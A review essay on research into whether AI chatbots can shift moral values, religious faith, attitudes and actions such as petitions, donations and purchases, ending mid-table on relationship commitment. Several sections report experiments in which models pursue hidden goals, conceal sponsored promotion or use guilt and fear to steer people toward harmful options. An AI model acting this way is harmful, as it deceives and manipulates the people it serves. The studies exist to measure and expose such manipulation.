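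No topic is a moral issue for everybody. According to one review, early restrictions on abortion in the United States grew out of disputes about medical licensing, and smoking was mostly a matter of taste until people began to moralise it in the last 50 to 60 years. Some people's views on abortion still reflect what they would want for themselves, or loyalty to a church. Researchers therefore ask each person how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale.

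Moral conviction differs from attitude strength. A football fan can be certain that his club is the best, and care about it enormously, without thinking that rival fans do anything wrong. Skitka and colleagues argue that importance and certainty cannot stand in for moral conviction, which predicts behaviour even after researchers adjust for them. Across 21 issues, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid in all times and places (0.44).

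Moral convictions also give way less to authorities and majorities. When the US Supreme Court let states decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide, people's moral convictions on the issue were a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier trust in the court. In another experiment, people who read about a legal decision that violated their convictions were more likely to steal the researchers' pen.

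Most of this evidence concerns social pressure, however, whereas a chatbot gives reasons. The psychologist Andy Luttrell, host of the podcast Opinion Science, describes research of his own that is closer to persuasion. In it, merely seeing an opinion as moral made it harder to change. But regarding a moral view as a fact might make a person more willing to hear evidence about it. Conspiracy believers regarded their theories as facts, and many changed their minds.

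### Sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Philip Tetlock's definition, quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, adds that a community treats the value as having "infinite and transcendental significance". In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca call such values protected and suggest that they are rules about actions that hold whatever the consequences. People who treat forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that fells trees even if the purchase wouldn't affect any trees. Lim and Baron found the same pattern in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and neither posturing nor strength of feeling seemed to explain it.

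Not every moral conviction is a sacred value. Carla might think a congestion charge is wrong because it hurts poor drivers most, and still accept it in a deal that paid for a new children's hospital. If the charge violated one of her sacred values, being offered such a deal would offend her.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested that reaction among people with a great deal at stake. They surveyed Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees, and Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises on offer. Some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, also ruled out any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people.

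Each person then read a hypothetical peace deal in one of three randomly assigned versions. One contained only the compromise, one added a material benefit, and one added a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers wrote two sets of deals for each group, of which these are examples:

| Group | Absolutists | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
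| 719 students | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| 535 refugees | About 80% | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |

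Among non-absolutists, the material benefit reduced opposition to the deal, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. The pattern held for students and settlers in every experiment, and absolutist refugees reacted in the same way. Some versions offered a life free of violence instead of money, and that backfired too. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) reports similar research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

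Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. They did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so they seem to have mattered because of what they acknowledged.

Because the researchers assigned the deals at random, the added benefit must have caused the extra anger. But the experiment was about bargaining. Nobody argued with the participants, and the researchers measured how they reacted to a deal, not whether their values changed.

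Other research suggests that people hold some values less absolutely than they say. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) report interviews with 50 students about 13 practices, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57 per cent of their answers, the students said that no benefit could ever make the practice acceptable. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would. They could do so for about half of these refusals, but withdrew only about a tenth of them. In later experiments, people refused less often when the harm was small or unlikely.

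Baron and Leshner's conclusion that protected values are open to challenge is true of only some of them. Students kept nine in ten of their refusals when challenged, including many for which they had just thought of an exception. Ginges and colleagues suspect that earlier laboratory studies made sacred values look weak because they asked undergraduates about unrealistic cases. A student loses nothing by giving up a rule about forests, unlike a settler who may lose a home by accepting a peace deal.

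### What the theories predict for AI

The most persuasive chatbots supply facts, usually about what a policy would cost or achieve. Such arguments should have little effect on a moral conviction, because they don't address the person's reasons for holding it. They might backfire if the value is sacred, because they treat it as something to be weighed against other things. Better wording should not help much either. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that describing the same options in different ways changed the choices of people with few protected values but not of people with strong ones.

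Backfire seems the least certain of these predictions. The settlers and students may have felt insulted because they were being offered money for something they held sacred. A chatbot that lists the benefits of a policy offers no payment, so it might bore a committed listener without angering them. It could also try the approaches that worked better. It could easily ask Anna to imagine a promise she ought to break, say to save a life. A symbolic concession would be harder, because a chatbot can suggest an apology but cannot make one on behalf of the other side.

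### Moving a moral judgement

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations can shift core moral values. They recruited 53 people, average age 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, and in another, a player passes the ball only to his close friends.

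After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For half of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating without revealing its aim. For the other half, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the scene again, and 47 of them rated all eight scenes a third time about two weeks later.

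| Conversation | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in both directions, and the changes appeared to last. But the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, and regression to the mean would move the ratings in the same directions even without the chatbot. The bottom row is a poor check on this because it combines scenes that started high with scenes that started low, so their drifts largely cancel out.

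Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by analysing control ratings that started high separately from those that started low. Neither set changed detectably within five minutes. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although the evidence for the shift towards leniency was only just statistically significant.

The two-week result is much weaker because the high control ratings had drifted down by then. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about level, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, which would also happen if the effect were fading.

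By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could explain much of both shifts. If the average rating is 5.8 and the reliability over two weeks is 0.6, scenes that people first rated 7.48 should come back at 5.8 + 0.6 × 1.68 = 6.81, which is the rating in the table. Scenes that started at 3.19 should come back at 4.23, which is about 70 per cent of the observed rise to 4.67. With a reliability of 0.8, regression would still account for half of the shift towards leniency and a third of the shift towards strictness. These reliabilities are guesses. A direct test would compare the first and third ratings of scenes that started at the same level, with and without persuasion.

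The scenes were also easy targets for persuasion. The researchers chose ones that an earlier group had rated moderately wrong, so that ratings could move either way, and that group's average confidence in its ratings was only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. The researchers did not measure participants' moral convictions. The chatbot did not consistently change how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved, which would be odd if the participants' values had changed.

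### Rules and outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change something more general than how people rate a single scene. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do. The other used utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being.

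Process dissociation can show whether people had moved towards rules or towards outcomes. Counting how often they accept harm for a greater good is not enough, because a person who would sacrifice one patient to save five may care about the five or may simply not mind harming people. The method uses ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would do a lot of good and ten in which a similar act would do little. In an invented pair, a doctor could test a dangerous drug on an unwilling patient, in one version to cure a fatal disease and in the other to treat acne. Someone following a rule against harm would reject both tests, while someone judging by outcomes would reject only the acne test.

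Suppose Anna rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where it would do little good, and in 6 of the 10 where it would do a lot. Her outcome score is how often a large benefit changed her answer, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Her rule score is how often she rejects harm when outcomes do not decide her answer, 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. Someone who rejected every harm would have an outcome score of 0 and a rule score of 1, while someone who accepted every harm would score 0 on both.

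In the first experiment, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then answered it again, and two weeks after that they answered all 20 alone once more. This experiment had no untreated group, so the effects are gaps between the two chatbots' groups:

| Score | Gap after the chats (SD) | Gap two weeks later (SD) | Share left |
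|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.90 | 0.53 | 59% |
| Outcomes | 0.98 | 0.73 | 74% |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged, so these gaps are not twice the effect of one chatbot. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, had an untreated group, unlike the first. In that experiment, the rule-based chatbot raised rule scores by 0.77 SD, and the outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores by 0.67 SD.

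These effects are large, and regression to the mean cannot explain them because participants were randomly assigned. Lyu and colleagues think the follow-up shows that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and in the middle session a chatbot had worked through all of them using a consistent line of argument. Two weeks later, some people may have remembered what they decided about a particular doctor or driver. A follow-up with new dilemmas could have distinguished a new moral outlook from a memory of old answers.

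The second experiment also asked about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed as policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot reduced support for almost all the proposals by raising people's rule scores. For abortion rights, this effect was −0.52 on a seven-point scale. They attribute this pattern to a reluctance to endorse any change that might do wrong. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

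This is an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying how much the chatbot raised rule scores by how strongly those scores are associated with views on the policy. Only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so the association between rule scores and policy views may have other causes. If religious people tend to have high rule scores and oppose abortion for other reasons, the estimated indirect effect will be negative even if the chatbot changed nobody's view of abortion. Directly comparing the groups' policy ratings would provide better evidence.

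### Advice without an agenda

Most people who consult a chatbot about a hard choice use one that has not been instructed to change their morals. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether these ordinary advice conversations alter which values people put first. The study asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, somebody had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

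For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each piece of advice, everyone answered a questionnaire about their values on a six-point scale.

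People who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal aims, relative to social ones such as caring for others and keeping traditions, than people who had only read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD), and most of it came from a greater concern with success and status. All three models had about the same effect. By the third dilemma, minutes later and without AI, the difference had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, partly because the reading group had drifted slowly in the same direction.

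Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a decision from the ranking of values that guides a person's life, which usually changes over years. After talking about a stranger's job offer, Anna might care more about ambition for 15 minutes. This brief change could still matter if she made a decision of her own in that time.

This study used a different dilemma and different questionnaire items at each stage, so participants could not repeat a remembered answer. In the two studies that found effects after two weeks, people answered the same questions every time. The comparison is imperfect because Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were not meant to persuade anyone, but it strengthens the suspicion that part of the lasting effect came from people remembering their earlier answers.

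### Judging a stranger and living by a value

People can change their judgment of an unfamiliar case without giving up a value they live by. Suppose Anna reads about a man who promised to attend a friend's wedding but went to work instead, and she rates his conduct 7 out of 9 for wrongness. A chatbot asks whether he might have lost his job by refusing to work, and whether he later made it up to his friend. She lowers her rating to 5. She now sees the man differently, but she may be as strict about promises as ever. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to raise such points when it argued for leniency, including the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. Anna would be giving up a value if she no longer felt bound by her own promises.

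Researchers can easily mistake a firm opinion for a moral conviction when the issue looks serious. In the talk *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, Skitka (2020) pointed out that people differ widely in whether their position on abortion, or on a dilemma about a runaway trolley, reflects a core conviction, though scholars often assume that such issues stir moral feelings in everyone. Someone can have a firm answer to the trolley dilemma without having any stake in it.

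No experiment seems to have measured people's moral convictions, or asked which values they would refuse to trade for money, before a chatbot argued against them. No study seems to have had a chatbot argue with believers about whether God exists. Lyu and colleagues' estimate for abortion is indirect, since it comes from chatbots that never argued about the policy. In the large studies of political issues, chatbots shifted opinion on average, and many participants must have held moral convictions about immigration or welfare. But the averages cannot show whether those participants' opinions shifted.

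Research on persuading people to eat less meat has so far used simulated people. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), one language model tried to persuade another that was playing a person. When the second model played someone stubborn, its stated intention to eat less meat fell at first, then began to rise after about three rounds. The early fall resembles a backfire effect, but may reflect only how the model portrays a stubborn person. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test with 80 simulated conversations per model.

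These theories would not be difficult to test on real people. Researchers could ask three questions about moral conviction and one about whether any benefit could justify giving way, then randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues from costs and benefits or one that argues from principle. Among people who initially gave the same rating to eating meat, for example, the theories predict that cost-benefit arguments will shift the ratings of those who see it as a matter of taste or health, but not those of moral vegetarians. Researchers could later ask what participants ate to see whether those who changed their answers also changed their eating habits.

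### Religious faith

Religious commitment usually includes moral convictions and sacred values, and adds practice and community. Suppose Carla is a Catholic who goes to Mass every Sunday, prays when she is worried and met most of her friends through her parish. A chatbot might persuade her that one argument for God's existence fails. She would still have Mass, prayer and her friends, and her belief may never have depended on that argument. Moral and religious conviction also do not always occur together. Skitka and colleagues report that the effects of moral conviction hold whether or not a person also sees the issue in religious terms.

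This suggests that faith should resist a single conversation better than most beliefs do, but it can still change over a lifetime. About 35 per cent of American adults have left the religious category in which they grew up, according to a survey cited in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), an audit of what models write to people considering such a change.

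The researchers sent 20 models short messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion for life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted to know what the model thought. The messages covered every ordered pair of 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, giving 182 messages per model and 3,640 replies in total. GPT-5.4 then scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six human raters scored 28 of the replies, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

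All the models supported some changes of belief more than others, though none openly campaigned for a religion. On average, the replies were most favourable to Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, meaning that they supported joining more than leaving. They were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Claude models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while the other companies' models tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven in how it treated different changes.

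The models also differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it, so the average looks neutral even though a real user might be pushed toward Buddhism or away from it. Israelsen and colleagues do not call every difference a bias, because some religions do not seek converts and some are hard to leave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that difficulty to an imaginary Jewish user considering becoming a Jehovah's Witness.

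The audit had no human participants, so it measures what models say, not whether anyone converts. Its imaginary user is also already close to leaving their religion. Even if such replies did influence people in that position, Carla feels no pull towards another religion, so she would have no reason to send the message.

AI might affect faith more through practice than through argument. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, some users described testing religious doctrines on a chatbot and treating its answers as a logical authority. A Christian wrote, "I feel like I'm starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God." This person had begun using the chatbot for some of what they used to seek in prayer, though nobody had argued with them about God.

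*Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports interviews in which people disagreed about this. Some liked guidance from outside their social circle because they could accept it without embarrassment. One participant worried that even small shifts in AI-written content could change the direction of a person's prayers, and another worried that prayer with an AI would turn into asking advice from something that is not God. These are the views of a few people, and neither study measured whether anybody's belief, attendance or membership changed. But if Carla took her worries to a chatbot instead of her priest, she could lose some of the contact that sustains her faith without hearing an argument against it.

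## From changed beliefs to changed attitudes and actions

Carla could drift away from her parish without giving up any of her beliefs. People also give up beliefs and go on living as before. Suppose Frank thinks that immigrants commit more crime than people born in his country. He wants less immigration and votes for a party that promises it. A chatbot shows him conviction figures that suggest the opposite, and he accepts them. He still wants less immigration, mainly because he thinks it drives up rents, and he votes for the same party at the next election.

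### Why each link can hold

Psychologists often describe the route from an argument to an act as a chain from belief to attitude to intention to action. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) discusses Ajzen and Fishbein's version, in which people's beliefs combine into something like a sum, with each consequence weighted by how likely the person thinks it is and how good or bad it would be. In this invented example, Frank's likelihoods run from 0 to 1 and his values from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

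| Frank's belief about immigration | At first | If he changes his mind about crime | If he changes his mind about rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises crime | 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 | 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 | −0.8 |
| It drives up rents | 0.9 × −3 = −2.7 | −2.7 | 0.4 × −3 = −1.2 |
| It fills hospital jobs | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attitude (sum) | −2.8 | −2.3 | −1.3 |

The likelihood of one belief falls by 0.5 in both cases, but Frank's attitude moves three times as far when that belief is about rents. Li, Pasek and Krosnick's *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes* (2025) also weights beliefs by certainty, and applies the model to American attitudes towards the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. If Frank is sure about rents but has only a hunch about crime, losing the hunch will change his attitude even less.

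A change of attitude may not alter what Frank intends to do. In Ajzen and Fishbein's account, his intention also depends on what other people expect of him and whether he feels able to act. His wife and friends may expect him to vote as they do, and he may care more about taxes than immigration. If he decides to switch parties, he still has to remember the date and get to the polling station.

Lee and Albarracín (2026) conclude in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* that the association between beliefs and behaviour is often modest and depends on context. In a model they review, a belief influences behaviour only if the person connects it with a goal. Frank's belief about crime might well decide whether he rents a flat in a district with many immigrants, because he wants to feel safe at home. It has less influence on a vote he casts to bring down rents.

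### Attacking the belief that carries the weight

Fact-checks reliably correct beliefs but hardly change attitudes. One possible reason is that the corrected beliefs often have little bearing on the attitude. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two large online experiments on this explanation. A language model asked participants about a deeply held attitude and drew out their focal belief, the one they described as central to it. Each participant then read a randomly chosen text: a factual argument against the focal belief, a factual argument against a "distal" belief (one relevant to the issue that the participant had not mentioned), or a placebo.

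Each kind of argument weakened the belief it targeted, and that belief was still weaker a week later. (*Beyond Belief Change* (Velez, 2026), a talk on what appears to be the same research, says ten days.) The argument against the focal belief changed attitudes more than the other kind did, and the change lasted longer.

This would explain why fact-checks achieve so little. Fact-checkers pick claims that are false and widely repeated, but they cannot know what each reader's attitude rests on. A fact-check about crime would correct Frank on a point that contributes 0.8 to a total of −2.8. Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic theories may be similar, since debunking a theory did not make participants warmer towards Jews on average.

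People sometimes give reasons that have little to do with why they hold a view, but the result suggests that many stated reasons do support the attitude, since refuting an unrelated reason would leave it unchanged. Participants may instead have changed their ratings to look consistent. A man who has just told a chatbot that rents are his main concern would look unreasonable if he accepted its figures on rents and didn't adjust his rating. Participants who read an argument against a distal belief didn't face this pressure, because they had never mentioned that belief. However, the wish to look consistent should fade within days, so it can't easily explain why the extra attitude change was also more durable.

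The levers study is harder to reconcile with these experiments. Some of its personalised models were given participants' stated reasons, but this made them only slightly more persuasive. Most likely, much of this targeting already happens in an ordinary conversation, because people bring up their reasons as they argue. Frank, for example, would probably mention rents in his first reply.

### Signing a petition

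In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions without revealing that aim. The causes included nuclear disarmament, the treatment of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Conversations took about seven minutes. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive campaign emails, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

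| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed a donation to the campaign group rather than elsewhere | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Gave part of their own bonus to the group | +4.9% of the bonus | Not measured |
| Clicked repeatedly to raise money for it (100 clicks at most) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The effect on clicking is no longer statistically clear if a petition about child poverty is excluded.

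Attitudes changed less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and support for the organisation by 0.18 SD. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

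There are too few data points to establish Hackenburg and colleagues' claim that the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The figures also compare versions of a chatbot rather than people, so we can't tell from them whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

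Directly comparing the instructions given to the model provides better evidence that attitudes and actions change for different reasons. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, with an effect on signing of 16.2 percentage points.

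The most effective strategy (23.7 pp) let the model choose freely among all the others. Implementation intentions came second (21.2 pp), with the model helping people plan exactly when and how they would act. Commitment escalation (20.6 pp) led people step by step from agreeing with a general value to pledging to act on it. The remaining four appealed to emotion, to the regret people might feel if they did nothing, to their self-image as someone who acts on their values, or to what one person can achieve. These differences are small compared with the effect all eight shared, so the choice of technique seems to matter less for signatures than for attitudes.

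The explanation may be that attitudes and actions changed in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the chatbot's effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported it. Political scientists use the term mobilisation for getting existing supporters to act. Someone who already supports better conditions for pigs doesn't need more facts about pigs to sign a petition, only a reason to do it now.

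A signature is therefore poor evidence that a commitment has given way. In most of these cases the chatbot probably helped people act on a view they already held. Likewise, it would be much easier for a model to get Frank to sign a petition for less immigration than one for more.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In their last experiment comparing AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well each raised money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

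The 2,888 participants chatted by text with Claude, with a canvasser, or, in the control group, with a model that discussed something non-political. The fundraising conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The estimate for the canvassers is rough, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave after talking with Claude gave 12.9 pence more on average than those who gave after talking with a canvasser.

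Having to type may have deprived the canvassers of some of their advantages. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about. The gap was widest on helping people plan how they would act, although Claude's only instruction had been to talk about impact. The high ratings on every mechanism may just mean that people felt convinced.

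Claude's effect was also much larger than the 4.9 per cent of the bonus that people gave in the first petition experiment. The charities and models differed, but so did the request, since the models in the petition experiment were trying to get a signature and Claude was asking for the donation itself. Claude also gave facts about what the money would do, which connects the belief to the act as Lee and Albarracín's review describes. A fact about what 50 pence buys makes that connection better than a fact about how many children are hungry.

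At the follow-up four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1, neither effect was still detectable. Claude's lead over the canvassers had shrunk to an estimated 1.4 pence, with a plausible range from 2.2 pence behind to 5.0 pence ahead. Nobody had made a new appeal in between, so the result doesn't show that people would resist a second request.

A charity benefits from a first donation even if the donor never gives again. A policy opinion that fades within a year may never influence anything, but someone has to be willing for only a few minutes to make a donation. AI's influence on one-off acts could therefore matter even if it doesn't change people's lasting attitudes.

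### Shopping with a biased assistant

Companies have an obvious reason to use this kind of influence on shoppers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Participants would receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

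| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, but told to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with labels could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but left people less able to tell which books it had promoted.

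Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real interest, because people who had merely gone along with it would have taken the dollar more often. That inference is reasonable, but about two thirds of all participants took the dollar. Most of them can't have cared much which book they got, so a chatbot that steered their choice overcame very little resistance.

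When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest still kept their book after learning that someone had tried to influence their choice.

### Hidden aims in money, health and personal problems

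In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to imagine themselves in three situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation offered one clearly better option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget, and one with a subscription that cost more in the long run. For the emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

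Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative model and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative model and either 35.8 per cent (according to the paper's abstract) or 28.3 per cent (according to its results section) with the neutral one, a large gap either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference.

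These people were advising an imaginary person about unbranded products, so their own money and friendships were not at stake. They had little information besides a short description and the assistant's advice. Their switches show that a trusted adviser can mislead people, which matters when people shop, but they are much weaker evidence of whether someone would give up a plan of their own.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind attached apparent consequences to similar choices. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), they report nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. Some versions had orders to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear, and others had only a hidden goal. The comparison group read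 cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could make a free commitment and one that would cost them part of a bonus. (The funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers later explained.)

| Subject | Changed people's stated view more than the cards? | Free commitment | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Signing a petition: yes | Donating: no clear difference |
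| Investment | Yes | Seeing an adviser: no clear difference | Investing the bonus: yes |
| Health | Mixed | Seeing an adviser: no clear difference | Buying a trial: no clear difference |

In the health experiments, the model instructed to manipulate people got more of them to switch their preferred supplement than the cards did, but there was no clear difference in how many acted on their new preference. So people can change their preference without acting on it. However, the cards were also one-sided, so the result means only that the model was not clearly better than the cards at getting people to act.

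The petition result calls for some caution because the petition participants were offered always matched their final view. If a chatbot converts more people to its side, more people will see that side's petition, and its signatures will rise even if nobody becomes more willing to act.

The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies on public policy when it was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions influenced views and actions on policy about equally. As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, most of the influence seems to have come from giving the model a hidden goal.

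### Cheap acts and costly ones

In these experiments, how much an act demanded of people predicted surprisingly little about whether AI could persuade them to do it. Gemini moved people to sign but not to donate on public policy, while on investments it affected what they did with their money but not whether they took up the free consultation. In the first petition experiment, the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the treatment group gave 12 pence more than the control group. That is about 4 per cent of their average bonus, close to the 4.9 per cent across all bonus sizes.

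But the range is only from nothing to a few pounds. Even a small change in price mattered in the bookshop, where almost everyone in a pilot test took the cash when the offer was $2 instead of $1. Participants were also spending money they had received minutes earlier, which probably felt less like their own than money already in the bank.

No experiment here tested a demanding act. After the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues named vaccination and dieting as open questions. After the fundraising study, they named large or recurring donations and the choice of a candidate. The election experiments recorded only voting intentions. These experiments hardly tested repeated acts either. The second £1 is the only case in which anyone measured the same act again months later.

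A demanding action gives people more time to change their minds or fail to follow through. Someone who agrees to a monthly donation can reconsider when the first payment leaves their account, ask their partner about it, or cancel later when money is tight. A charity could test follow-through by randomly assigning willing supporters to a chatbot, a canvasser or a plain web page, asking each for the same monthly sum, and counting how many in each group are still paying a year later.

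Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret. Researchers could offer a chatbot in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results with those from other districts, but the effect would have to be large enough to show up in totals that include everyone who never used it.

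## Commitment to partners and other close relationships

Persuasion experiments have not tested demanding acts such as leaving a partner, and no published experiment seems to have measured whether talking with an AI changes a person's commitment to a real partner. But psychologists know a good deal about why couples stay together, and several recent trials have measured things close to commitment, such as willingness to apologise after a quarrel, satisfaction with other people's company, and attachment to an AI companion.

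### The investment model

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model is one of the best-tested accounts of why people stay in relationships. In this model, commitment means intending to stay and feeling attached to the relationship for the long run. It rises with satisfaction, which is how rewarding the relationship is compared with what the person expects from one. It also rises with investments, which are what the person would lose by leaving, such as shared years, a home or mutual friends. It falls as the alternatives, including living alone and finding someone else, become more appealing. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) developed a questionnaire that measures commitment and these three factors.

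Suppose Anna and Tom have been married for twelve years when Tom loses his job. They quarrel about money and hardly speak in the evenings. Their neighbour Ben is getting on just as badly with a woman he has just started seeing. In this invented example, satisfaction, investments and alternatives are each scored from 0 to 10. Commitment is satisfaction plus investments minus alternatives, and people leave when it falls below zero.

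| | Satisfaction | Investments | Alternatives | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, ordinary year | 8 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
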